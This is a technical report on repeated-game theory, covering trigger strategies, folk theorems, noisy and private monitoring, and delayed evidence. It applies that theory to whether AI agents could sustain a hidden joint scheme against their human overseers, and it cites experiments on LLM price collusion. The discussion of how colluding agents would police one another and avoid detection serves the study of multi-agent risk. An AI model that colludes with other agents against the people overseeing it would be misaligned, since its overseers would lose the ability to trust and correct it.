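# Imperfect and private monitoring as a limit on cooperation among AI agents in repeated games

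## Repeated games, punishment and what players can observe

A repeated game models a long relationship in which the same players meet again and again, and each can base its actions on what it saw the others do before. Economists use such games to study cartels, business partnerships and other arrangements that no court enforces. Their central finding is that players who care enough about the future can keep a bargain on their own, because each expects the others to punish a breach. But the players need evidence to punish a breach, and much of the theory concerns players whose evidence is poor.

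The question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what can go wrong when many AI systems act at once, treats collusion as a separate danger alongside miscoordination and conflict. The worrying case here is a joint scheme, which is a plan that several AI agents with different goals pursue together against the interests of the humans overseeing them. No outsider would enforce such a plan, so the agents would have to enforce it on one another.

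### The worked game

The stage game is the single round that the players repeat. In the worked example, two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

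Wolitzky (2024) uses these payoffs in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of MIT lectures, for a partnership whose members can work or shirk. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by defecting, because A saves the cost of cooperating and still keeps whatever B gives. The same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the stage game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, both players would prefer 2 each to 0 each, but they cannot get it in a single round. From here on, "defection" will mean, more broadly, breaking the agreed course of action for one's own gain, openly or secretly.

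### The threat of permanent punishment

Repetition changes a player's incentives because defecting today may bring punishment in later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², and so on. The factor also reflects the chance that there is a next round, so a perfectly patient agent that faces a one-in-ten risk of shutdown after every round has a δ of 0.9. Theorists usually multiply the discounted total by (1−δ) to turn it into an average per round, so that a payoff of 2 in every round forever is worth 2.

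Suppose both players adopt a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until a sign of defection arrives and then punishing. In its harshest form, the grim trigger, the punishment is to defect for ever. A player who keeps the bargain earns 2 in every round. A player who breaks it earns 3 once and then 0 for good, which is worth 3(1−δ) on average. Keeping the bargain pays when

2 ≥ 3(1−δ), or δ ≥ 1/3.

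At a discount factor δ of 0.2, a breach is worth 2.4 and cooperation collapses. A breach is worth 1.5 at a δ of 0.5 and only 0.3 at 0.9. Cooperation requires a δ of only 1/3, which patient players would have even if they expected a two-in-three chance that the current round was their last.

The threat is also credible, because once the punishment has begun, both players defect and neither can gain by stopping alone. An equilibrium is "subgame perfect" if, as here, the strategies remain best replies to each other after every possible history.

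Milder punishments can require more patience. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) analyzes a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. The grim trigger sustains cooperation in this game if δ is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and so punishes a single defection for only one round, needs a δ of at least 2/3. In this report's worked game, both thresholds are 1/3. Both strategies need very little memory. Garrido-Merchán points out that one bit is enough for a grim trigger, while an agent that carries nothing over from earlier rounds can sustain only mutual defection.

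### The folk theorem

The grim trigger supports one bargain, the even split at 2 each, and the folk theorem covers the others. It is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

Which bargains are possible depends on feasibility and on each player's minmax payoff. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by some mixture of the four outcomes in the table, for instance by taking turns. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the worked game, the worst B can do to A is defect, and A's best response is to defect too, so the minmax payoff is 0 for each player. No player would accept an average below 0, since it can guarantee itself that much. The possible bargains are therefore the feasible pairs with both payoffs above 0, which form a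 four-sided region on a graph with corners at (0, 0), (2, 2), (8/3, 0) and (0, 8/3).

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. As above, players keep to the plan, and if anyone deviates, they play the stage-game equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, replaced the stage-game equilibrium payoff with the minmax payoff as the floor, using subgame perfect equilibria. The two floors coincide in the worked game. In other games the minmax payoff is lower, and holding a cheating player to it may lower the punishers' own payoffs too. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is a period of mutual punishment followed by a return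 to the plan, with the punishment period restarting if either player fails to carry out its part.

With three or more players, the theorem also requires the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. This lets the group reward those who carried out a punishment without also rewarding the cheat. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, all three players always receive the same payoff, so they cannot punish one player without punishing everyone, and the game lacks low-payoff equilibria that the theorem would otherwise allow. Agents with different goals do not share payoffs in this way, so a difference in goals does not by itself put them outside the theorem.

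The bargains it allows can be very unequal. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, but only B cooperates in even rounds. A then averages about 2.5 and B about 0.5. B will accept this if refusing means getting 0 forever, but B must be much more patient than under the even split. The grim trigger now requires a δ of about 0.77 from B, up from 1/3. When shares are unequal, the main risk is that the player with the smallest share will defect.

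The theorem assumes that the game has no known last round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that with a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is defection throughout. The theorem also shows only which outcomes are possible, so a group of agents still has to agree on a particular bargain. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, and Garrido-Merchán remarks that reporting that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of such a game therefore conveys almost nothing.

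### Four kinds of monitoring

Everything so far assumes perfect monitoring, in which every player sees exactly what every other player did. Two petrol stations across the road from each other come close to this, since each can read the other's price sign.

Under imperfect public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal of one another's actions. Wolitzky's example, which goes back to the economists Green and Porter, is a group of firms that each decide how much to produce and then observe a single market price. A low price may mean that one firm produced more than expected, or that customers bought less that month. The firms can't tell which, but they all know that they saw the same price, so they can start and stop a punishment together. Versions of the folk theorem still hold because of this.

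Trigger strategies can fail altogether under private monitoring, where each player sees its own noisy signal and does not know what the others saw. For example, suppose shops can offer secret discounts and observe only their own sales. A shopkeeper who has a bad week cannot tell whether a rival offered a discount or fewer customers came, and a rival that offered no discount does not know that the week was bad. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) lists secret price-cutting, trade in goods of uncertain quality and errors of observation as applications, and attributes the mathematical difficulty of the subject to the players' lack of common information. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004) attributes the practical difficulty to punishments, which are hard to start at the same time when each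 player has different evidence.

Under almost-public monitoring, players receive private signals that nearly always agree, as when two business partners each read the same monthly accounts and one occasionally misreads a figure. Even if misreadings are very rare, neither partner can be certain what the other read. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, define monitoring as almost public when the probability that all players receive a given signal is close to the probability of that signal in a comparison game with public signals.

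### False alarms and detection

Two numbers describe how good a signal is. Let each signal be either good or bad. The false alarm rate, p, is the probability of a bad signal when everyone cooperated. The detection rate, q, is the probability of a bad signal when someone defected. Perfect monitoring corresponds to p = 0 and q = 1. If p and q are equal, the signal is worthless, however often it comes up bad. Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a missed defection, which has probability 1−q, a Type II error; *Test-then-Punish* (2026) builds a folk theorem for imperfect monitoring on tests that keep both in check. (Readers who turn to Wolitzky's lectures should know that the letters there stand for the chances of a good signal.)

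With private signals, p and q leave out an important factor, the correlation between players' signals. Signals are conditionally independent if, given the actions, each player's signal comes from a separate draw. In the standard case, which Mailath and Morris describe, each player misreads the other's action with probability ε, independently of whether the other player makes an error.

Suppose the error rate is 5 per cent, both players cooperated, and A receives a bad signal. If the signals are conditionally independent, the chance that B also received a bad signal is still 5 per cent, so B probably received a good one. If the signals are almost public, B very probably received a bad signal too. A's best guess about what B will do next is therefore very different in the two cases, even though p and q can be the same in both.

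### From detection to deterrence

Weak detection raises the minimum δ needed for cooperation in the worked game. Suppose there are no false alarms, and a defection triggers permanent punishment only when a public signal exposes it, which happens with probability q. A single defection gains 1 now but, with probability q, loses the 2 per round that cooperation would have brought. Cooperation then requires δ ≥ 1/(1+2q). The threshold is 1/3 when detection is certain, as before, and rises to 1/2 when q is 0.5, 0.83 when q is 0.1, and 0.98 when q is 0.01.

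False alarms make matters worse, and a theorem from joint work with Sugaya, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, presents, shows by how much at best. In any Nash equilibrium, under public or private monitoring, the gain a player could make by deviating is at most

√[ δ/(1−δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff ].

Detectability measures how far the deviation shifts the probabilities of the signals. For a single good-or-bad signal, it equals (q−p)²/[p(1−p)]. When p = q, detectability is zero and no amount of patience can deter a profitable defection. If players cooperated in every round, their payoffs would never vary, so the variance term would make the right-hand side zero. Therefore, if false alarms are possible, the worked game has no equilibrium in which players always cooperate.

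Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents respond to what they can observe. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derived the general form of the threshold above for two competing sellers, then had agents running on a small open-weight model from DeepSeek set prices against each other. The researchers did not tell the agents to collude. When both agents were told to value future profits and could see each other's past prices, their prices settled about 22 per cent above the competitive level. When one of the two saw only its own prices, sales and profits, the figure fell to 7 per cent. The theory predicts a fall, but the experiment cannot show that fear of undetected undercutting caused it, because an agent that cannot see its rival's prices will also find it harder to settle on a common price. Differences in patience also reduced the markup,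 which was 10 per cent when a patient agent was paired with one that cared only about the present round.

AI agents with different goals would need to police one another in a joint scheme, since each might leave the risky work to the rest or betray the plan to humans. Agents that wanted exactly the same outcome would have little need to. Because the scheme has to stay hidden from humans, its members cannot openly report what they do. Punishment deters a defector only if the defection changes what the other agents see, and only if they then act on it. Could the agents count on either condition?

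## Noisy signals that everyone sees

Players who all see the same noisy signal can still coordinate punishment, but they will sometimes punish one another when no one has defected. How much they lose from these mistakes depends on how clearly the signal distinguishes cooperation from defection and, even more, on whether it reveals who defected.

### Price wars without cheating

The economist George Stigler thought that secret price cuts were the greatest obstacle to collusion in an industry that newcomers could not enter. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a closely related problem in the market described earlier, where firms choose their output in private and see only a price that also varies with demand. The firms agree to hold output down to keep the price high, and they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls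 below the trigger, every firm returns for a fixed number of rounds to the output it would choose without a cartel (the Cournot output, which is the stage game's Nash equilibrium). Then they all cut output again.

A firm that secretly produces more than its share earns more today, but it pushes the price down, which makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if these two effects balance at the agreed output, so that no firm gains by producing a little more.

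In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out because demand is sometimes low enough to push the price below the trigger. Each firm can work out the others' incentives, so it knows that they kept to the agreement and that weak demand caused the low price. The firms still fight the price war because, while the others produce the Cournot output, each firm's best reply is to do the same. If the firms routinely overlooked low prices, none of them would have a reason to restrict output.

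In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars are part of how a successful cartel works. Many economists had read them as a sign that an industry's firms kept trying and failing to form one. A later section considers whether real cartels behave as the model describes. Because the wars cost the firms so much profit, the firms restrict output less than a monopolist would in normal times. This gives up some profit but weakens the temptation to cheat, so the wars can be shorter or rarer. Green and Porter thought that such an elaborate arrangement would more naturally come from an explicit agreement than arise by itself.

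### What symmetric punishment costs

Suppose that after each round of the worked game both players see the same public signal, either good or bad, with false alarm rate p and detection rate q. The grim trigger does badly here because a false alarm will sooner or later end cooperation for good. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the first false alarm arrives after 20 rounds on average. Two players using the grim trigger then average 1.38 each at a δ of 0.9 and 0.34 at a δ of 0.99. Greater patience lowers the average because patient players put more weight on the distant future, when they are almost certainly defecting.

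Agents can do better by punishing less. After each bad signal, they can hold a public lottery with a small chance of permanent defection and a large chance of carrying on as before, or they can defect for a limited time.

The best they can achieve follows from two conditions. Let u be each player's payoff when both cooperate, g the gain from defecting, and v the average payoff per round over the whole relationship. Let L be the amount by which a bad signal lowers each player's future average. While the players cooperate,

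v = (1−δ)u + δ(v − pL).

A defector gains g in the current round and raises the chance of a bad signal from p to q. The punishment deters it if

δ(q−p)L ≥ (1−δ)g.

The players want the smallest L that satisfies this, since they will suffer it after every false alarm. Putting that value into the first equation gives

v = u − g·p/(q−p).

The result comes from *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991). Wolitzky derives it for the worked game and shows that this payoff is the highest the players can get in any equilibrium in which both always act alike. The payoff does not depend on the discount factor δ, which determines only whether the players can reach it. In the worked game, they can if δ ≥ 1/(1+2q−3p). With no false alarms (p = 0), this is the threshold of 1/(1+2q) from the previous section.

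The table gives the results for a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Its last column shows how long each punishment lasts on average when players are very patient.

| Detection rate q | Best payoff | Minimum δ | Rounds of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.075 or less | 0 | none | – |

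The last column also shows why more patience does not help. When q is 0.08, a defection raises the chance of punishment by only 3 percentage points, so the punishment has to be about 33 times as large as the gain from defecting, which takes about 100 rounds of mutual defection. False alarms come after every 20 rounds of cooperation on average, so the players cooperate for only 20 rounds out of every 120, and their average payoff per round is a sixth of 2, or 0.33. More patient players could deter a defection with a smaller chance of permanent punishment, but they would also mind that punishment more, and the two changes cancel out. At a detection rate of 0.075, the punishments eliminate the entire gain from cooperation.

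Only the ratio of q to p affects the payoff. Players who catch a mere 1 per cent of defections can still average 1.89 if they have false alarms in only 0.1 per cent of rounds, although they need a δ of 0.98. A signal that rarely reveals anything can therefore support a bargain, provided that honest players almost never trigger it. (Shorter rounds can worsen the ratio, which matters for the subtle defections of the next section.)

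The ratio is worse in larger groups. Suppose that each cooperating member has an accident in 1 per cent of rounds, that a defector has one in 50 per cent, and that the members learn only whether anyone had an accident. With u still at 2 and g at 1, two members can average 1.96 each and ten members can average 1.79 each, but a group of about 70 gets nothing from cooperating. In that group, someone has an accident in about half of all rounds even when everyone cooperates, so one defection raises the chance of an accident too little to sustain cooperation.

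### Payoffs as promises

The strategies so far punish both players equally. Finding out whether the players could do better by treating each other differently would mean searching through infinitely many strategies. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) found a way to work with payoffs instead. The method applies to perfect public equilibria, in which the players base their actions only on the public signals and their strategies remain best replies to each other after every sequence of signals.

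The idea is to treat each player's future payoff as a promise that depends on the next signal. The method has three steps.

1. Choose a set W of payoff pairs that might serve as promises.
2. For each pair v in W, find actions for the current round and a promised pair w(y) for every possible signal y. The promises must also come from W, and they must make the accounts balance, so that v equals (1−δ) times the current payoffs plus δ times the expected promise.
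3. Check that, given these promises, neither player would gain by choosing a different action in the current round.

If every pair in W passes, W is "self-generating", and every pair in it is the payoff of some equilibrium. In the equilibrium for a given pair, the players first take the actions found for that pair. The signal then determines a new pair, which is also in W and so has its own actions and promises, and the players repeat this step forever. Wolitzky explains that W has to be bounded because otherwise the players could justify any payoff today by promising a larger one tomorrow and never delivering it.

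In the worked game with p = 0.05, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, let W contain all equal pairs from (0, 0) up to (1.89, 1.89). To generate the top pair, both players cooperate, and they are promised 1.89 each after a good signal and 1.64 each after a bad one. A cooperating player expects 0.1 × 2 from the current round plus 0.9 × 1.877 from the future, a total of 1.89. A defector expects 0.1 × 3 plus 0.9 × 1.765, which is also 1.89, so defecting brings no gain.

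The promise of 1.64 must also be generated, which a public lottery does with an 87 per cent chance of returning to the top pair and a 13 per cent chance of moving to (0, 0). Mutual defection, followed by another promise of (0, 0) whatever the signal, generates the bottom pair. The lottery uses only the best and worst points of W. This illustrates the "bang-bang" property, which Abreu and colleagues proved for a class of optimal solutions and which makes these equilibria much easier to compute.

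### Signals that identify a suspect

In this example, a bad signal has to lower both players' promised future payoffs, because it is equally bad news about each of them. If it instead moved payoff from A to B, A would have a stronger reason to cooperate, but B would have a reason to defect to trigger the transfer. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) showed that the loss disappears for sufficiently patient players when signals carry information about who deviated.

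Suppose the public signal in the worked game can take three values. It can be clear, point to A or point to B, with these probabilities:

| | Clear | Points to A | Points to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Only A defects | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Only B defects | 45% | 5% | 50% |

Suppose also, as in an argument of Wolitzky's, that the players can pay each other money publicly. Whenever the signal points to one of them, that player pays the other 2.22. Defecting raises a player's chance of paying by 45 percentage points, which costs it 1 on average and cancels the gain from defecting. As long as both cooperate, each pays as often as it receives, so both average the full 2. If a player refuses to pay, both players defect permanently, so a player with a δ above about 0.53 would rather pay.

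The same evidence is much less useful without the names. If the players learned only that the signal pointed to somebody, the false alarm rate would be 10 per cent, the detection rate 55 per cent, and the best symmetric payoff 1.78. Names matter even more when detection is poor. If a defection raises the chance of a signal against the defector only from 5 to 8 per cent, symmetric punishment cannot support any cooperation. With names and payments, the players can still average 2 each, although the payment rises to about 33 and the minimum δ to about 0.94. When a signal identifies a suspect, even if it is usually wrong, noise means that the players must be more patient, but it does not reduce the payoff they can achieve.

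Players without money can compensate each other through future play. For example, A might cooperate in some later rounds in which B is allowed to defect. In the worked game this is wasteful, since each such round lowers A's payoff by 3 relative to mutual cooperation and raises B's by only 1. Fudenberg and colleagues avoid this waste by aiming for slightly lower payoffs and relying on the players to be patient.

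For example, suppose the target is 1.9 each, and a circle of radius 1 lies inside the region of possible bargains and just touches the target at its top right. Every promise has to stay inside the circle. Transfers move the promise sideways, and because the circle curves away beneath it, a transfer that wastes nothing would end up outside. But the players earn 2 in the current round against a target of 1.9, and this surplus lets them set the promises a little further inside. At a δ of 0.9, the circle falls away by about 0.06 over the distance of the transfer, while the surplus provides only 0.016 of room. At a δ of 0.99, the circle falls away by 0.0005 and the room is 0.0014, so the promises fit inside the circle at 0.99 but not at 0.9. As players become more patient, the transfers they need shrink in proportion to 1−δ, and the waste shrinks in proportion to (1−δ)².

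The general theorem requires the signals to meet two conditions. In the Stanford lecture notes *Repeated Games II*, Levin (2006) compares these conditions to the problem of identifying parameters in statistics.

- **Individual full rank** means that, for given actions by the others, each of a player's actions leads to its own distribution of signals, which no mixture of the player's other actions can reproduce. Without it, some deviations could be invisible.
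- **Pairwise full rank** means that for any two players there is some combination of actions at which a deviation by one never produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by the other. Without it, the group might see that somebody had deviated and still not know whom to charge.

When each player has two actions, the second condition requires at least three signals, so the good-or-bad signal fails it and the example above has the minimum number needed. If both conditions hold, and the feasible payoffs have as many dimensions as there are players, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above the minmax level. Noise that would ruin a symmetric bargain then affects how patient the players must be, but not the range of possible bargains.

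They can come close to the full 2 each, but without money they cannot reach it. As Levin explains, averaging exactly 2 each requires 2 each in every round. Both players would then have to receive the same promise after every signal, and a player whose future doesn't depend on the signal will defect. In some other games, players whose actions interfere strongly with one another can reach exactly efficient payoffs even with limited monitoring, as Van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2015) showed in *Efficient outcomes in repeated games with limited monitoring*.

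### A partnership that cannot find the shirker

Some joint work leaves no evidence of who did it. In *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) studied two partners who each choose how much effort to put into a project. Both see whether the project succeeds, but neither sees the other's effort. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, capped at 1. Each partner gains 1 if the project succeeds and loses k times the square of their own effort.

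When k is 2.8, selfish partners in a single round make little effort and expect a payoff of 0.27 each. If they could commit to the efficient effort, they would each get 0.36. In the repeated game, their average equilibrium payoff never exceeds 0.30, however patient they are, provided they discount the future at all, so repetition brings them at most just over a third of the possible improvement.

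A failure is equally likely whichever partner slightly reduces effort, so it gives them no reason to shift payoff from one to the other. The best equilibrium instead eliminates false alarms by having each partner put in an effort of 0.5, which is above the efficient level and makes success certain. A failure would then mean that somebody had shirked, and it would lead to low effort forever. Failure never happens in this equilibrium, but the partners lose payoff by always working more than is efficient.

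Radner and colleagues contrast this with a relationship in which only one side's conduct is hard to observe, such as an employee's effort. An employee whose effort shows only in noisy results must receive more than the average after good results and less after bad ones. The employer can receive correspondingly less after good results and more after bad ones, because the employer does not need incentives from the same results. When both sides need incentives from one shared result, both must be rewarded at once after a success, which is possible only if their average payoff stays below the maximum. The loss therefore comes from hidden effort on both sides combined with a result that does not distinguish between them.

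### Players who do not know the error rates

All the constructions above assume that the players know the signal probabilities exactly. In the three-signal example, both know that an honest player is suspected in 5 per cent of rounds. If the true figure for A were 6 per cent, A would transfer about 0.02 more to B per round than it received. That would be tolerable if the transfers were in money. But when players compensate each other through future play, they calculate every promise from the assumed probabilities. If those are wrong, the promises are wrong after every sequence of signals, and so are the incentives that depend on them.

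*Folk Theorems, Second Version* revisits the theorem for public monitoring but requires the players' incentives to hold for every set of signal probabilities within some distance of the assumed one. However small that distance is, efficiency and incentives are no longer compatible. This is a serious objection for any newly formed group, which would have no record from which to estimate how often honest members look guilty.

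Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2008), in *Perfect Public Ex-Post Equilibria of Repeated Games with Uncertain Outcomes*, reach a more favorable result by letting the players learn. In their model, the true probabilities are one of finitely many possibilities, and the players do not know which. Fudenberg and Yamamoto look for strategies that are an equilibrium whichever possibility is true, so the players' beliefs about it do not matter. This helps because those beliefs will diverge, as each player knows its own past actions and the others do not. Players can still base their later actions on what the signals have shown. The paper's folk theorem holds if the signals meet the two rank conditions and also reveal the true probabilities, even when one player is deviating.

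The last part is hard to satisfy. Suppose the worked game has a single good-or-bad signal, and the players know that its false alarm rate is either 5 or 8 per cent. If bad signals turn up in 8 per cent of rounds, both players may be honest and the false alarm rate may be 8 per cent. Alternatively, the false alarm rate may be 5 per cent and the detection rate 8 per cent, with one player defecting all along. No amount of data can distinguish these two cases. Fudenberg and Yamamoto give an example of a partnership whose payoffs stay inefficient, even though the partners can learn the true probabilities from the signals and a folk theorem would hold if they knew them from the start. The learning argument therefore answers the objection only for groups that can check their error rates in a way that a defector cannot distort.

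The players may not know one another's patience either. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that must remain an equilibrium across a range of high discount factors. This requirement rules out little under perfect monitoring and more as monitoring gets worse. Poorly informed players depend more on randomizing between actions. A player will randomize only if it is exactly indifferent between those actions, and a small change in the discount factor can remove that indifference. With public signals, a folk theorem still holds in a special case where each player's action produces its own independent signal and the players share a public lottery.

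### AI advisers who cannot see who advised whom

In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that applies this line of work to competing AI systems. They consider several AI advisers, such as large language models from different companies, each of which tells a large population of clients how to act. The clients meet at random and play many copies of the same game at once. The advisers are the real players, and each one's payoff is the total payoff of its clients. After every round, an adviser can see how often clients in each role took each action, but not which adviser advised which client.

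The paper illustrates the difficulty with a heist. A planner, a burglar and a driver are each questioned and must name one of the other two. If the accusations run in a circle, the evidence is inconclusive and all three score 0. If two of them name the third, the third scores −2.1 and the other two score 1 each. Three advisers each guide 80 per cent of the clients in one role and 10 per cent in each of the others. They could all agree to recommend the circle, but in a single round each could gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose 1 per cent too many burglars name the planner. The advisers know that one of them has deviated. The adviser that guides most of the burglars is an obvious suspect, but either of the others guides enough burglars to have done it.

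Shaki and colleagues solve this by putting the advisers under review one at a time. The adviser under review follows the plan in most rounds, but in occasional rounds that it secretly picks at random, it runs a test by telling all its clients in a given role to take the same action. Everyone knows how many clients it has, so they can calculate the largest shift it could cause alone. If another adviser is secretly deviating, one of its deviations will eventually fall in the same round as a test, and the combined shift will be too large for the adviser under review to have caused alone. The group then clears that adviser and starts to review the next. When the deviator itself comes under review, no such shift clears it, and rounds depart from the plan more often than tests alone would explain. The others then punish it for a fixed number of rounds.

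With this procedure, sufficiently patient advisers can come close to any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its minmax payoff. An adviser can divide its clients among actions in infinitely many ways, so the theorem does not follow from that of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, which covers a finite number of actions.

The assumptions are strong. Clients always obey, the game never changes, and everyone knows each adviser's share of the clients, or at least the probabilities from which the shares are drawn. The population is also so large that the observed frequencies are exact. The advisers therefore have to work out which of them is responsible for what they observe, but without the noise that a real group would usually face as well. Shaki and colleagues present the work as theory about a possible future and make no claim about systems in use. A group with something to hide would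 also risk detection, because the test moves work only if they visibly shift what the clients do, and an outsider watching the same frequencies could notice the shift.

The result is also only an approximate equilibrium, in which no adviser can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. The group can choose a smaller ε if its members are more patient, but this method cannot bring ε to zero. The number of tests in a review varies by chance, so the group has to tolerate some variation, and an adviser under review can pass off a few real deviations as tests and go unpunished if they fit within that tolerance. An approximate Nash equilibrium also does not guarantee that the other advisers would find it worthwhile to carry out a punishment when the time came.

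## Subtle, delayed and final defections

In the models discussed so far, players learn something about each round as soon as it ends, and another round always follows in which they can punish. Defecting is more tempting when the evidence comes late, when a single round reveals very little, or when there is no later round.

### Evidence that arrives late

Suppose that a defection in the worked game always comes to light, but the other player can react to it only L rounds after it happens. A player who defects once will then defect in every round until the punishment starts, because further defections cannot make a permanent punishment any worse. The defector earns 3 for L rounds and 0 afterwards, which is worth 3(1−δ^L) on average. Keeping the bargain is worth 2, so cooperation requires

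δ^L ≥ 1/3.

The minimum δ is the familiar 1/3 when L is 1, 0.90 when L is 10 and 0.99 when L is 100. If players discount the future only because the relationship might end, cooperation can survive a lag of ten rounds when the chance that the relationship ends is below about 10 per cent per round, and a lag of a hundred rounds when that chance is below about 1 per cent.

Agents that interact very quickly escape this problem if the lag is a fixed number of rounds, because their δ from one round to the next is almost 1. But the lag is often fixed in calendar time, for instance because the damage takes weeks to appear, and then speed does not help. Halving the length of a round doubles L but leaves δ^L the same, because δ^L is the weight that a player puts on payoffs one lag from now. If a relationship has a 1 per cent chance of ending each day, cooperation can survive a lag of at most about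 109 days, however often the players meet. If the chance is 10 per cent, the limit is about 10 days.

Signals can be noisy as well as late. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) offers a simple solution for lags with a known upper limit. If players can always react to a round's signals within ten rounds, they can divide the game into ten "threads", the first consisting of rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on, the second of rounds 2, 12, 22, etc. In each thread they react only to signals about earlier rounds of the same thread, all of which have arrived by then. Each thread is therefore an ordinary repeated game with no lag and a discount factor of δ^10 instead of δ.

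With this method, players who are patient enough can get any payoff that patient players could sustain without the lag. For example, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a detection rate of 50 per cent, the best symmetric payoff is still 1.89, but the minimum δ rises from 0.54 to 0.94. The method works only if each signal is dated. In the paper's example, two friends send each other gifts by post, and the postmarks supply the dates. According to its 2013 abstract, *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* extends the folk theorem to accurate observations that arrive after fixed delays, which differ between pairs of players.

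Random lags are harder to handle, because a player who has seen nothing yet does not know whether the others have. Fudenberg and colleagues space the threads far enough apart that nearly every signal arrives in time, and they use strategies that tolerate the rare exceptions. This gives a folk theorem for two players whose signals are almost perfectly accurate when they arrive, provided that nearly all signals eventually arrive. If one player will probably never learn what happened, the other has little reason to consider how its actions affect later rounds.

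For larger groups with noisy public signals, the paper lets players message one another after every round. It also requires that when one player has seen nothing, another player probably has seen the signal. Without this condition, a player who had seen nothing could invent a report with little risk of being contradicted.

### Shorter rounds and weaker evidence

When monitoring is perfect, shorter rounds help players cooperate, because a defector gains less before punishment begins. When signals are noisy, a shorter round also produces less evidence, and the effect on cooperation depends on the kind of evidence.

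Suppose the worked game's payoffs accumulate at the same daily rate whatever the length of a round. In one version, an accident happens on 5 per cent of days if both players cooperate and on 50 per cent if one defects. The best symmetric payoff is 1.89 with daily rounds and rises towards 1.92 as rounds become shorter.

In another version, defection makes breakthroughs less likely. A breakthrough happens on 50 per cent of days if both players cooperate and on 5 per cent if one defects, so the bad signal is a day without a breakthrough. With daily rounds, the best symmetric payoff is only 0.89. With half-day rounds, players see no breakthrough 71 per cent of the time even when both cooperate, against 97 per cent when one defects, and symmetric punishment can no longer support any cooperation. Players can therefore deter sabotage that leaves traces, almost regardless of how short the rounds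 are, but they may be unable to deter a quiet lack of effort.

The distinction goes back to Pearce and colleagues, who also showed that patient players can benefit from learning less often. The weak signal in the previous section had a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a detection rate of 8 per cent, and allowed a payoff of 0.33. Suppose the players now see their signals only after every second round, and punish only if both signals were bad. If both players are honest, this happens in 0.25 per cent of pairs of rounds, and a single defection raises the figure to 0.4 per cent. The ratio between these rates is still 8 to 5, but one threat now deters defection in two rounds, so false alarms reduce the payoff per round by half as much. The payoff rises to 1.17. But each punishment has to last about 570 rounds instead of 100, and the minimum δ rises from 0.99 to about 0.998.

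The delay is essential to this arrangement because a player who learned after the first round that its signal was good would know that no punishment could follow, and would defect in the second.

Firms that watch a price continuously cannot avoid seeing the early signals. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) studied two firms that sell identical goods and see only a noisy price that depends on their total output. They proved that if information arrives continuously, without sudden events, collusion becomes impossible as the time between decisions shrinks.

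The worked game shows the same pattern. Suppose the players see such a price and discount the future at 1 per cent a day, and a defection lowers the price's daily average by one standard deviation of the noise. The players choose the best cutoff they can and punish whenever the average price over a round falls below it.

| Length of a round | Best symmetric payoff |
|---|---|
| 120 days | 0 |
| 30 days | 2.00 |
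| 1 day | 1.96 |
| 1 hour | 1.05 |
| 30 minutes | 0.38 |
| 15 minutes | 0 |

Cooperation fails with 120-day rounds because a defector can profit for too long before anyone reacts, and with very short rounds because of false alarms. Over an hour, a defection shifts the average price by only a fifth of a standard deviation. As rounds get shorter, the gain from defecting for one round shrinks in proportion to the round's length, but the false alarm rate needed to deter it shrinks only roughly with the square root of the length. False alarms per day therefore increase until the price wars cancel out everything the players gain by cooperating. Cooperation is most valuable at some length in between, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz also found in their model.

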